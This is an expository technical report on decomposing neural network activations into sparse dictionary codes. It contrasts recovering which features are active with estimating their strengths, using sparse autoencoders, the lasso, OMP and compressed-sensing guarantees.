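# Support Recovery and Amplitude Estimation in the Decomposition of Neural Network Activations

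## What are the two questions in decomposing an activation?

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A language model has one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning that a person could name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, therefore look for a better description of the activation. A common approach is to write it as a sum of a few fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength, where each direction stands for some property of the input, such as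 being in French. A method that decomposes an activation this way has to answer two questions, which properties are present and how strongly, and it can get one right and the other wrong.

### Features as directions

Let $y$ be an activation with $m$ entries. The model behind the decomposition is

$$y = Dh + \varepsilon .$$

The dictionary $D$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $N$ columns. Each column $d_i$, called an atom, is a unit vector. The vector $h$ is the code. Its entry $h_i$ is the amount of atom $i$ in the activation, and most entries are zero. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. In this model, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as one of these directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the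 last step, from feature strengths to the activation, is linear.

That step is an assumption, and it seems to hold for some concepts and fail for others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites the success of linear probes and of steering along single directions as evidence for the assumption, and representations that need several interacting dimensions as evidence against it. The survey calls the assumption a useful approximation.

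Superposition occurs when there are more features than dimensions ($N > m$). At most $m$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $m$ dimensions, so some atoms must overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on features that were active most of the time stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, while those trained on rarely active features stored more than two, in overlapping directions. It is less certain that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, because units that respond to many unrelated things can also arise in other ways.

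Overlap causes interference. Projecting the activation onto atom $i$ gives

$$\langle d_i, y\rangle = h_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle d_i,d_j\rangle h_j + \langle d_i,\varepsilon\rangle ,$$

so the reading for one feature picks up a share of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand: three atoms in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has inner product −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the projections are $(t, -t/2, -t/2)$. Setting the negative numbers to zero, an operation known as ReLU, returns the correct code. If all three are active with equal strength, the atoms cancel, the activation is zero, and no method can tell this input from an empty one.

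Between these extremes, the readout can get the amplitudes wrong with or without getting the support wrong. The code (1, 1, 0) produces projections of (0.5, 0.5, −1), so after the ReLU the readout has the right two features at half their strength. The code (1, 0.4, 0) produces (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), so the ReLU sets the second feature to zero.

A better readout might do better, but the activation alone does not determine the coefficients. The three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged. For example, (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (5, 5, 4) all produce the same $y$. Any dictionary with more columns than rows has this ambiguity. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that each activation is consistent with infinitely many codes, and that a network can represent concepts linearly even when no linear map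 can recover them.

Choosing among the codes requires an extra assumption, usually sparsity, meaning that only $k$ features are active on any one input, with $k$ far smaller than $N$. Bricken and colleagues describe the task as inverting a "very rectangular matrix", which is possible only because the answer is sparse. They expect sparsity because the features known in language models are mostly rare, and because superposition in the toy networks appeared when features were rare. In the example above, (1, 1, 0) is the only code without negative entries that uses just two atoms. Sparsity does not always determine the code, though. If negative coefficients are allowed, (0, 0, −1) also fits, with a single atom. Compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that studies such problems, gives conditions on $D$ and $k$ under which the sparse code is unique.

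### The sparse autoencoder

Given a dictionary, one could search for a sparse code separately for every activation. Bricken and colleagues wanted a method that would scale to billions of activations. They also worried that an iterative search might be "too strong" and find features that the network itself has no means of reading. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which replaces the search with one fixed formula:

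$$\hat h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(y-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat y = D\hat h + b .$$

The first half, the encoder, subtracts a constant vector $b$ from the activation, applies a linear map $W$, adds a bias $c_i$ for each atom and sets negative results to zero. The second half, the decoder, is linear: it multiplies each atom by its coefficient and adds the results. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ together to minimise, over a large set of activations,

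$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\hat h\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. It stands in for the number of active atoms, which gradient descent can't minimize because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 units.

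The atoms must have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every atom to compensate, with no gain in sparsity. Fixing the length also sets the unit for the coefficients, since doubling an atom's length halves its coefficient without changing which atoms are active.

For each atom, the encoder computes one number before the ReLU. If that number is zero or less, the atom counts as absent; if it is positive, it is the atom's strength. Because the encoder uses the same number to determine both whether an atom is active and how strongly, a change that improves one estimate can make the other worse. Suppose interference often pushes the number up to 0.3 on inputs where the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes these false activations but also subtracts 0.3 from every true one. Larger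 encoder weights can correct this at one particular strength, but then stronger occurrences come out too high and weaker ones too low. The L1 penalty also lowers the coefficients, an effect known as shrinkage.

### Measuring each kind of error

The support of a code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients,

$$S = \{\, i : h_i \neq 0 \,\},$$

and the amplitudes are the values $h_i$ for $i$ in $S$. Barin-Pacela and colleagues build this division into their model of how codes arise: nature first draws a set $S$ of at most $k$ active concepts, then draws their values. An estimate $\hat h$ has a support $\hat S$ of its own, and one can compare the two sets without looking at the values.

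*Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) uses the strictest comparison, counting an estimate as correct only if $\hat S = S$. With thousands of atoms, graded measures are more informative. Precision is the share of atoms in $\hat S$ that are active, $|S\cap\hat S|/|\hat S|$. Recall is the share of active atoms that $\hat S$ contains, $|S\cap\hat S|/|S|$. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

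For amplitudes, the bias is the average of $\hat h_i - h_i$ over the truly active atoms, and shows whether the estimates run systematically low or high. The L2 error, $\|\hat h - h\|_2$, measures the overall distance between the codes. It is less pure than it looks, because its square splits into three sums:

$$\|\hat h-h\|_2^2=\sum_{i\in S\cap\hat S}(\hat h_i-h_i)^2+\sum_{i\in S\setminus\hat S}h_i^2+\sum_{i\in\hat S\setminus S}\hat h_i^2 .$$

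Only the first concerns the strength of correctly chosen atoms. The others come from missed and spurious atoms and weight each mistake by its size, so a spurious atom with a tiny coefficient adds very little.

Take a true code of (2, 1, 0, 0) and two estimates of it.

| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | (1.4, 0.7, 0, 0) | (2, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
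| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bias on the active atoms | −0.45 | −0.025 |
| L2 error | 0.67 | 0.09 |

A has the correct support but underestimates both strengths by 30%. B has the strengths almost right, but half of the atoms it lists are absent from the true code. Neither precision nor L2 error ranks the two correctly for every purpose. A is better for listing the features present in this input, but B is better for subtracting the first feature from the activation, since subtracting A's estimate would leave behind 0.6 of the feature's original strength of 2.

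Both estimates are also easy to correct with the right information. Dividing A by 0.7 makes it exact. Discarding every coefficient below 0.1 gives B the correct support, but would remove any real feature that weak.

### Scores that mix the two

With real activations nobody knows the true code, so researchers often use the reconstruction error, $\|y-D\hat h\|_2$. This error compares activations, so different mistakes in the code can cancel. Suppose that atoms 1 and 2 in the example are perpendicular, and that atoms 3 and 4 lie 60° to either side of atom 2, in a plane perpendicular to atom 1. All four fit into three dimensions, so this is a small case of superposition. Here $d_3+d_4=d_2$, so the two spurious coefficients of 0.05 add up to exactly the 0.05 of atom 2 that is missing from B. B therefore reconstructs a noiseless activation perfectly with half of its atoms wrong, while A has a reconstruction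 error of 0.67. The L1 penalty is only slightly lower for the true code (3λ) than for B (3.05λ). The penalty can also favour A over the true code, because A's training loss of 0.45 + 2.1λ is below the true code's 3λ when λ exceeds 0.5.

This also happens at larger scale. Shi and colleagues discuss a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Encoders based on matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time, reconstructed the benchmark's activations well but scored poorly on recovering the features. The overlaps between the true directions improved the reconstruction but did not help the encoders find those directions.

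Where the true codes are available, as in synthetic data, a common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each estimated atom with a true one, computes the correlation between their coefficients across many inputs, and averages over the pairs. The zeros and the nonzero values enter the same correlation, so support errors and amplitude errors can produce the same score. Consider a rare feature whose strength, when active, is uniform between 0 and 1. One estimate has the correct support but always returns the same strength when the feature is active. As the feature becomes rarer, this estimate's correlation with the truth approaches $\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2} \approx 0.87$, where $\mu = 1/2$ is the mean strength and $\sigma^2 = 1/12$ its variance. A second estimate gives the exact strength whenever it fires but misses a quarter of the occurrences at random. Its correlation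 approaches $\sqrt{0.75}$, also about 0.87. MCC also ignores any constant rescaling, so an encoder that multiplied every true coefficient by 0.7, as A does, would have a perfect MCC of 1.

### From regression to interpretability

Statisticians first drew this distinction in linear regression, where $y$ holds an outcome for each of $m$ subjects, the columns of $D$ are $N$ candidate explanatory variables, and $h$ holds their effects. Decomposing an activation is the same kind of problem, with the dimensions of the layer in place of the subjects. The main difference is that a statistician has measured $D$, whereas an interpretability researcher usually has to learn it.

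Variable selection identifies which variables matter, and estimation determines the size of their effects. Forecasting $y$ is a third goal, close to reconstruction. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review, accepts a few superfluous variables in a forecast if their coefficients are small, which describes estimate B fairly well. But for someone modelling a biological network, who wants to know the true connections, it ranks predictive accuracy second. The goals can conflict even within one method. The lasso is least squares with an L1 penalty, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) that the penalty that gives the best predictions can select the wrong variables with probability tending to one. A larger penalty can select the right ones.

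In compressed sensing the usual aim was to recover a signal, so L2 error was the natural measure. Wainwright pointed out that a small L2 error does not guarantee the correct support. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (Omidiran and Wainwright, 2008) matches each measure to a use: distance between codes for compressed sensing, predictive loss for forecasting, and support recovery for scientific interpretation. By that division, interpretability researchers should care most about the support, although those who edit activations also need the amplitudes.

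Sparse decompositions of learned representations are older than SAEs. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace them through a decade of work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. In one of those studies, by Faruqui and colleagues (2015), people picked the odd word out of a group with 57% accuracy when the groups came from the original embeddings and 71% when they came from sparse codes. Such a test shows that people can make sense of a coordinate, but not whether the coordinate is active on the right inputs or at the right strength.

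Amplitudes became a separate topic in 2024, when Wright and Sharkey described "feature suppression" in SAEs. Klindt and colleagues identify this with the shrinkage that Tibshirani described for the lasso in 1996. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) distinguished two uses of the encoder's output, detecting which features are active and estimating their magnitudes. They argued that the L1 penalty is necessary for detection but biases the magnitude estimates, and designed an SAE that computes the two separately and penalises only the detection.

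## When can the set of active features be recovered?

A method that separates detecting features from estimating their amplitudes, like the gated SAE, still has to detect the right features. Compressed sensing theory is most informative about when this is possible if the dictionary $D$ is known and only the code is unknown. Klindt and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic for neural networks. It is still useful as a best case, because a method that fails to recover the support when given the true atoms will rarely do better with estimates of them.

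Even with a known dictionary, "recovery" can mean that the sparse code is unique (no other code with as few atoms produces the same activation), that an efficient algorithm finds that code, or that the algorithm returns exactly the right support despite noise in the activation. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) treats uniqueness separately from efficient search, because finding the sparsest code is a combinatorial problem. Recovering the exact support under noise requires its own conditions, and a dictionary can guarantee a unique code without meeting them.

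### Uniqueness

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active atoms, produce the same activation. Their difference $v$ satisfies $Dv = 0$ and has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms is linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, credits Donoho and Elad, and Gribonval and Nielsen, with the resulting theorem that every code with $k$ atoms is unique if and only if the spark is greater than $2k$. The three atoms at 120° in the previous section have a spark of 3, so the theorem covers codes with one atom but not (1, 1, 0), which produces the same activation as (0, 0, −1).

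Most dictionaries have a far larger spark. Any $m+1$ vectors in $m$ dimensions are linearly dependent, but atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely contain no smaller dependent set. In 4,096 dimensions, their spark is therefore 4,097, and every code with up to 2,048 active atoms is unique, however many atoms the dictionary has.

That number is too good to be of much practical use. The spark treats a set of atoms that is almost dependent as independent, and in such a set two very different codes can produce nearly the same activation, which a little noise would make indistinguishable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that computing the spark of a given dictionary is typically intractable. They use the restricted isometry property (RIP) instead. A dictionary has the RIP of order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

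$$(1-\delta_s)\|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dv\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_s)\|v\|_2^2$$

for every vector $v$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. Let $s = 2k$ and let $v$ be the difference between two $k$-atom codes. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, the two activations are at least $\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$ times as far apart as the codes. The code is then unique, and there is also a margin against noise. A random Gaussian dictionary has this property with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(N/k)$.

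### Searching for the code

Trying every possible support is infeasible because there are about $10^{22}$ ways to choose 5 atoms out of 65,536. The general problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm works for every dictionary. Practical methods either build up the support one atom at a time or replace the count of active atoms with something easier to minimise.

Matching pursuit selects one atom at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the residual and finds the atom with the largest absolute inner product with it. It adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient, subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual, and repeats. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects atoms by the same rule but recomputes all the chosen coefficients by least squares after each selection, so it never picks the same atom twice.

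The lasso takes the second route. For each activation, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y-Dh\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1 .$$

The factor ½ only simplifies the formulas below ($\lambda$ here corresponds to $2\lambda$ in the SAE loss of the previous section). Basis pursuit, the noiseless version, finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce $y$ exactly. Both problems are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

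FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is a standard way to solve the lasso. Each iteration moves the code a short way down the gradient of the squared error, then shrinks every coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount, setting to zero any that would change sign. FISTA also extrapolates from the two most recent codes, so it reaches the same solution in fewer iterations than ISTA, the version without extrapolation. If the code starts at zero and its coefficients must be non-negative, the first ISTA step is a linear map followed by a negative bias and a ReLU. An SAE encoder has the same form but does no further iterations.

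### The coherence guarantee

The coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Tropp proved that, without noise, both OMP and basis pursuit recover every code with

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

active atoms, including the amplitudes. For OMP the reason is short. Let $a$ be the largest amplitude in the code. The atom with that amplitude has an inner product of at least $a(1-(k-1)\mu)$ with the activation, since each of the other $k-1$ active atoms can take away at most $a\mu$. For an inactive atom the inner product is at most $ak\mu$. When the first number exceeds the second, which is the inequality above, OMP must start with an active atom. The new residual is again a combination of active atoms, so the same argument applies to every later step.

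How many atoms does this cover in a realistic case? Take 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary, is

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}}\approx 0.015 ,$$

so even a perfect arrangement of the atoms would guarantee recovery of no more than 33 active ones. Random atoms are worse. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, include a short proof that, for atoms with random entries of $\pm1/\sqrt m$, the chance of any pair overlapping by more than $\mu$ is at most $N^2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. With these sizes the bound drops below one at $\mu\approx0.104$. A coherence of about 0.1 covers five active atoms.

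The guarantee is so weak because $\mu$ depends only on the pair of atoms that overlap most. Two near-duplicates among thousands of well-separated atoms make it weak even for inputs that involve neither. Tropp therefore also defines a cumulative coherence $\mu_1(k)$, the largest total overlap between one atom and any $k$ others, and proves recovery whenever $\mu_1(k-1)+\mu_1(k)<1$. In one of his examples, the atoms are decaying signals and atoms $i$ and $j$ have inner product $\beta^{|i-j|}$, so each atom overlaps appreciably only with its neighbours. For $\beta=0.2$, the coherence condition guarantees recovery of up to two active atoms, while the cumulative condition guarantees it for any number.

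Tropp derives both results from a sharper condition. Let $D_S$ contain the active atoms, and fit each inactive atom $d_j$ by least squares as a linear combination of them. If the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than one for every $j$, OMP and basis pursuit both succeed. For OMP this condition is essentially the best possible. Checking it requires already knowing which atoms are active. A very similar quantity determines whether the lasso selects the right atoms.

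### What a linear readout costs

Guarantees based on the RIP require far fewer dimensions than those based on coherence. According to *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026), recovery by L1 minimisation is stable for all $k$-atom codes at once if $\delta_{2k}<\sqrt2-1$. Random dictionaries meet this condition with a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(N/k)$, which grows roughly linearly with the number of active features, whereas the number required under coherence grows with the square of that number.

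These results are for nonlinear algorithms, which can use one feature's estimate to correct another's. Garg and colleagues asked what happens if each feature has to be read by a single fixed vector $b_i$, so that $\langle b_i,y\rangle$ is within $\epsilon$ of $h_i$ for every $k$-atom code with entries between −1 and 1. The readout vector need not equal the atom. For two features, for example, each readout can be perpendicular to the other feature's atom, which removes the interference completely even if the atoms overlap. But with many more features than dimensions this freedom does not help much. Garg and colleagues proved that the required dimension is at most of order $k^2\log N$ and at least of order

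$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac Nk .$$

The factor of $k^2$ arises because interference can add up. If $k$ active atoms each disturb a reading by $\mu$ in the same direction, the total error is $k\mu$, so the overlaps must be smaller than $\epsilon/k$ to keep the error below $\epsilon$. Random atoms have overlaps of order $\sqrt{\log N/m}$, which gives $m$ of order $k^2\log N$. To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues showed that in too few dimensions some readout vector overlaps by more than $\epsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ atoms of other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates only those features shifts the reading by more than $\epsilon$.

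Garg and colleagues also showed that using a threshold to tell active features from inactive ones does not avoid the lower bound. The same bound applies even when features are simply on or off and each readout only has to fall on the correct side of its own threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not help, because they preserve the order of the readings. An encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU therefore has the same limits as a linear readout.

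Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the two formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. The 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model lie in between. Both figures leave out unknown constant factors, so they show how far apart the two requirements are but not whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for either.

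The 20,000 is also a worst-case figure. It has to cover the one input in which all the overlaps happen to line up, and most inputs are kinder. Vompa fixed a support first, drew the atoms independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and let the amplitudes be anything up to 1 as long as they did not depend on the atoms. The overlaps are then as likely to be positive as negative and largely cancel, so the interference grows like $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. Without noise, simple projection onto the atoms gets every coefficient right to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

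$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta} .$$

A Gaussian approximation of the same interference closely matched the failure rate observed in simulations, in settings where failures were rare. The simulations used up to 4,096 atoms and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting.

So a linear readout also needs only about $k\log N$ dimensions for a typical input, but the constants matter. If all active features have strength 1, a threshold at one half separates them from the inactive ones as long as every error is below 0.5. For a million features, 100 active, and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, not far below the worst-case estimate. With 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows for 31 active features. Weak features are much harder to recover. If one active feature has strength 0.1 and the rest have strength 1, the errors have to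 stay below 0.05, which takes a hundred times as many dimensions.

An earlier paper, *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), proved that a one-step ReLU encoder approximately recovers non-negative codes with independent entries if the atoms overlap little and the biases are set from the mean activation, and that its accuracy improves as the codes become sparser. This is limited evidence that the encoder finds the support, because the paper measured the absolute error averaged over all the coefficients, most of which are zero. If 100 of a million features are active with strength 1, an encoder that always outputs only zeros has an average error of 0.0001.

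### Exact support under noise

In general, a small amount of noise in an activation can greatly change its sparse code. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that recovery is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is suitably structured. Stability here means that the L2 error in the code is bounded, so the recovered code can still include spurious atoms with small coefficients.

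The conditions for an exactly correct support follow from the lasso's optimality conditions. At the minimum, no small change to any coefficient can lower the objective. For an atom with a nonzero coefficient, the gain in fit must exactly balance the penalty, and for an atom at zero the gain must be no larger than the penalty:

$$d_i^\top(y-D\hat h)=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat h_i)\quad\text{if }\hat h_i\neq0,\qquad |d_j^\top(y-D\hat h)|\le\lambda\quad\text{if }\hat h_j=0 .$$

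Now suppose that the estimate has the correct support $S$ and the correct signs, collected in a vector $s$. Write $G=D_S^\top D_S$ for the inner products between the active atoms, and assume that $G$ is invertible. Substituting $y=D_Sh_S+\varepsilon$ into the conditions for the active atoms gives

$$\hat h_S=h_S-\lambda G^{-1}s+G^{-1}D_S^\top\varepsilon .$$

The residual is then $\lambda D_SG^{-1}s+P\varepsilon$, where $P$ removes the part of the noise that the active atoms can explain. Each inactive atom has to satisfy

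$$\left|\lambda\, d_j^\top D_SG^{-1}s+d_j^\top P\varepsilon\right|\le\lambda .$$

If these inequalities hold, and the noise and the penalty leave every entry of $\hat h_S$ nonzero with its original sign, the lasso recovers the support.

Without noise, $\lambda$ cancels from the last inequality, and what remains is a condition on the dictionary and the signs alone:

$$\left|d_j^\top D_SG^{-1}s\right|\le1\quad\text{for every inactive }j .$$

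Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, named the strict version, with "less than 1", the irrepresentable condition. The vector $G^{-1}D_S^\top d_j$ contains the coefficients from approximating the inactive atom by the active ones. The condition requires the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the sign of its active feature, to be less than one in absolute value. Tropp's condition requires this for every combination of signs. For regression with a fixed set of variables, Zhao and Yu proved that if the irrepresentable condition holds by some margin, the lasso selects the right variables with probability tending to one as the data grow. They also proved that no choice of penalty achieves this if the condition fails.

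To test how much the condition matters in practice, they also ran the lasso 1,000 times on each of 100 random designs with 32 variables, five of them relevant, and checked whether any penalty gave the correct signs. The success rate was close to 100% when the left-hand side of the condition was below 0.8 and close to zero when it was above 1.3, and it fell most steeply around 1.

Zhao and Yu also simulated how often random designs satisfy the irrepresentable condition when all the nonzero coefficients are positive. Their sampling amounts to drawing as many Gaussian atoms as there are dimensions, so there is no superposition. Even so, with 256 atoms the condition held in only 19.5% of draws when 32 were active, and in none when 64 were active. They also showed that the coherence guarantee, which applies to dictionaries with small overlaps, implies the irrepresentable condition.

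Noise adds a second requirement, on the amplitudes. Let $1-\eta$ be the largest left-hand side of the irrepresentable condition, so that $\eta$ is the room to spare, and let the noise have independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation $\sigma$. To keep every inactive atom out of the support, the noise term $d_j^\top P\varepsilon$ must stay below $\lambda\eta$ for all of them. Each of these terms has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, and the largest of $N$ such terms is around $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the penalty has to be about

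$$\lambda\approx\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}}{\eta} .$$

But the penalty also lowers the coefficients of the active atoms, by $\lambda G^{-1}s$. A feature weaker than this drops out of the estimated support, so the lasso can find the exact support only if every active amplitude is at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log N}$.

For 65,536 atoms, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is 4.7. In the easiest case, with almost perpendicular atoms, a feature must be roughly five times as strong as the noise in a single direction, plus an allowance for the noise in its own coefficient. The whole noise vector in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about $64\sigma$, so a feature can be recoverable while contributing far less to the activation than the noise does. The logarithm also applies to methods other than the lasso, because even if all the atoms were perpendicular, tens of thousands of readings of pure noise would include some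 above $4\sigma$, and a researcher could not tell these from real features of that strength.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many dimensions the lasso needs when the atoms are random Gaussian vectors and the amplitudes are large enough. It succeeds with probability tending to one if $m$ is above

$$2k\ln(N-k)+k+1$$

by any fixed proportion, and fails with probability tending to one if $m$ is below it by any fixed proportion. The formula can be read off from the irrepresentable condition. For random atoms, $d_j^\top D_SG^{-1}s$ is approximately Gaussian with variance $k/(m-k-1)$. The largest of $N-k$ such values stays below 1 when $2\ln(N-k)\cdot k/(m-k-1)$ does, and solving for $m$ gives the threshold. In Wainwright's simulations with 128, 256 and 512 atoms, the success rate rose from near zero to near one around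 the predicted point, and more abruptly for the larger problems.

Unlike the scaling laws above, this threshold includes its constants. With 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 atoms, the limit is about 176 active features. Recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 2,860 dimensions, which is three times the 920 given by the formula without constants but still fewer than 4,096. When the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction of the number of atoms, $N$, basis pursuit can recover a number of active atoms proportional to $N$ from noiseless activations, but Wainwright showed that the lasso can recover only about $N/\log N$ from noisy ones.

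### A failure with three atoms

The lasso can get the support wrong even without noise. For example, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be perpendicular, let $d_3$ have cosine 0.6 with each of them, and let the true code be (1, 1, 0). The three atoms are linearly independent, so only this code produces the activation, and basis pursuit recovers it. But the best approximation of $d_3$ by the active atoms is $0.6d_1+0.6d_2$, whose coefficients sum to 1.2, so the irrepresentable condition fails.

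Solving the optimality conditions with all three coefficients positive gives

$$\hat h\approx(1-1.43\lambda,\;1-1.43\lambda,\;0.71\lambda)$$

for $\lambda$ below 0.7. The third feature is absent from the input, yet it has a positive coefficient for every such $\lambda$, however small. At $\lambda=0.01$ the estimate is about (0.986, 0.986, 0.007). Its L2 distance from the true code is $2.14\lambda$, which vanishes as $\lambda$ does. The amplitudes converge to the truth while the support stays wrong.

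No positive penalty makes the lasso return the true support {1, 2}. Between $\lambda=0.7$ and $\lambda=1.2$ it returns only the third atom, which is inactive, and from 1.2 upwards it returns no atoms.

The spurious atom appears because substituting it for part of the two real ones lowers the L1 penalty. Adding an amount $t$ of $d_3$ allows the first two coefficients to fall by $0.6t$ each, so the L1 norm falls by $1.2t-t=0.2t$ and the penalty falls by $0.2\lambda t$. The part of $d_3$ outside the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$ has squared length $1-0.72=0.28$ and adds $0.14t^2$ to the squared-error term. For small $t$, the penalty falls by more than the error term rises, and the objective is lowest at $t=0.2\lambda/0.28\approx0.71\lambda$.

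OMP also makes an error at the start. It picks the absent feature, $d_3$, first because that atom's inner product with the activation is 1.2, while the other two atoms' inner products are both 1. If OMP stops after two atoms, as it would if set to $k=2$, it has one of the real features and the spurious one. If it continues to a third, its least-squares step finds the exact code and gives $d_3$ a coefficient of zero.

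The irrepresentable condition depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as the angles between atoms. If the true code were (1, −1, 0), the two contributions of 0.6 would cancel and the condition would hold easily. Zhao and Yu demonstrated the effect of signs with 1,000 simulated observations of three variables, the third correlated at 2/3 with each of the others. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant third variable first and never dropped it as the penalty fell. When they were −2 and 3, the lasso selected the right variables at a suitable penalty. This is a disadvantage for SAEs, whose coefficients cannot be negative. If an inactive atom points partly towards several active ones, its overlaps with them always add up.

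A wrong support of this kind is often easy to repair by discarding small coefficients. In *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, Meinshausen and Yu (2009) replaced the irrepresentable condition with a requirement that small groups of variables not be too close to linearly dependent. They proved that the lasso's estimated coefficients still converge to the true ones, that it selects the important variables with high probability, and that any falsely selected variables have very small coefficients. In the three-atom example, discarding coefficients below 0.1 gives the right support for any $\lambda$ under 0.14, and a refit then restores the amplitudes. A cutoff also removes weak real features, so this repair too requires active features to have a minimum amplitude.

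### What real activations may violate

For this report's example layer, which has 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the number of active features that a guarantee covers ranges from 5 to 2,048, depending on the task and the assumptions made.

| Task | Active features covered | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The sparse code is unique | 2,048 | Atoms in general position, no noise |
| The lasso finds the exact support | about 176 | Random atoms, support fixed in advance, all amplitudes well above the noise |
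| OMP or basis pursuit finds every code | 33 at most | Lowest coherence that the Welch bound permits, no noise |
| A linear readout finds the support, with 99% probability | 31 | Random atoms, support fixed in advance, equal amplitudes, no noise |
| OMP or basis pursuit finds every code | 5 | Coherence of random atoms, no noise |

The larger numbers for practical algorithms depend on randomness, but a trained network's feature directions are not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. The overlap helps when both are present, since each raises the reading of the other, but it does harm when features that usually occur together do not, as in a text about Christmas in July. As in the three-atom example, if the direction for "Christmas" has a cosine of 0.6 with those for "December" and "presents", which are perpendicular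 to each other, a text about a birthday in December can produce a small spurious "Christmas" coefficient.

The guarantees for random atoms also assume that the support is independent of the directions. In a trained network the two are connected, because training adjusts the directions to the combinations of features that occur in the data. As a result, frequent combinations may be easier to decode than the theory for random atoms predicts, and rare ones harder. Recovery accuracy averaged over typical inputs would then be weak evidence of accuracy on unusual inputs.

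The minimum-amplitude result also relies on the noise $\varepsilon$ being independent Gaussian error of equal size in every direction. In an activation, however, $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary leaves out, which may include entire features that have no atom. An omitted feature disturbs the same atoms in the same way each time it is active, and a penalty chosen for random noise does not account for this.

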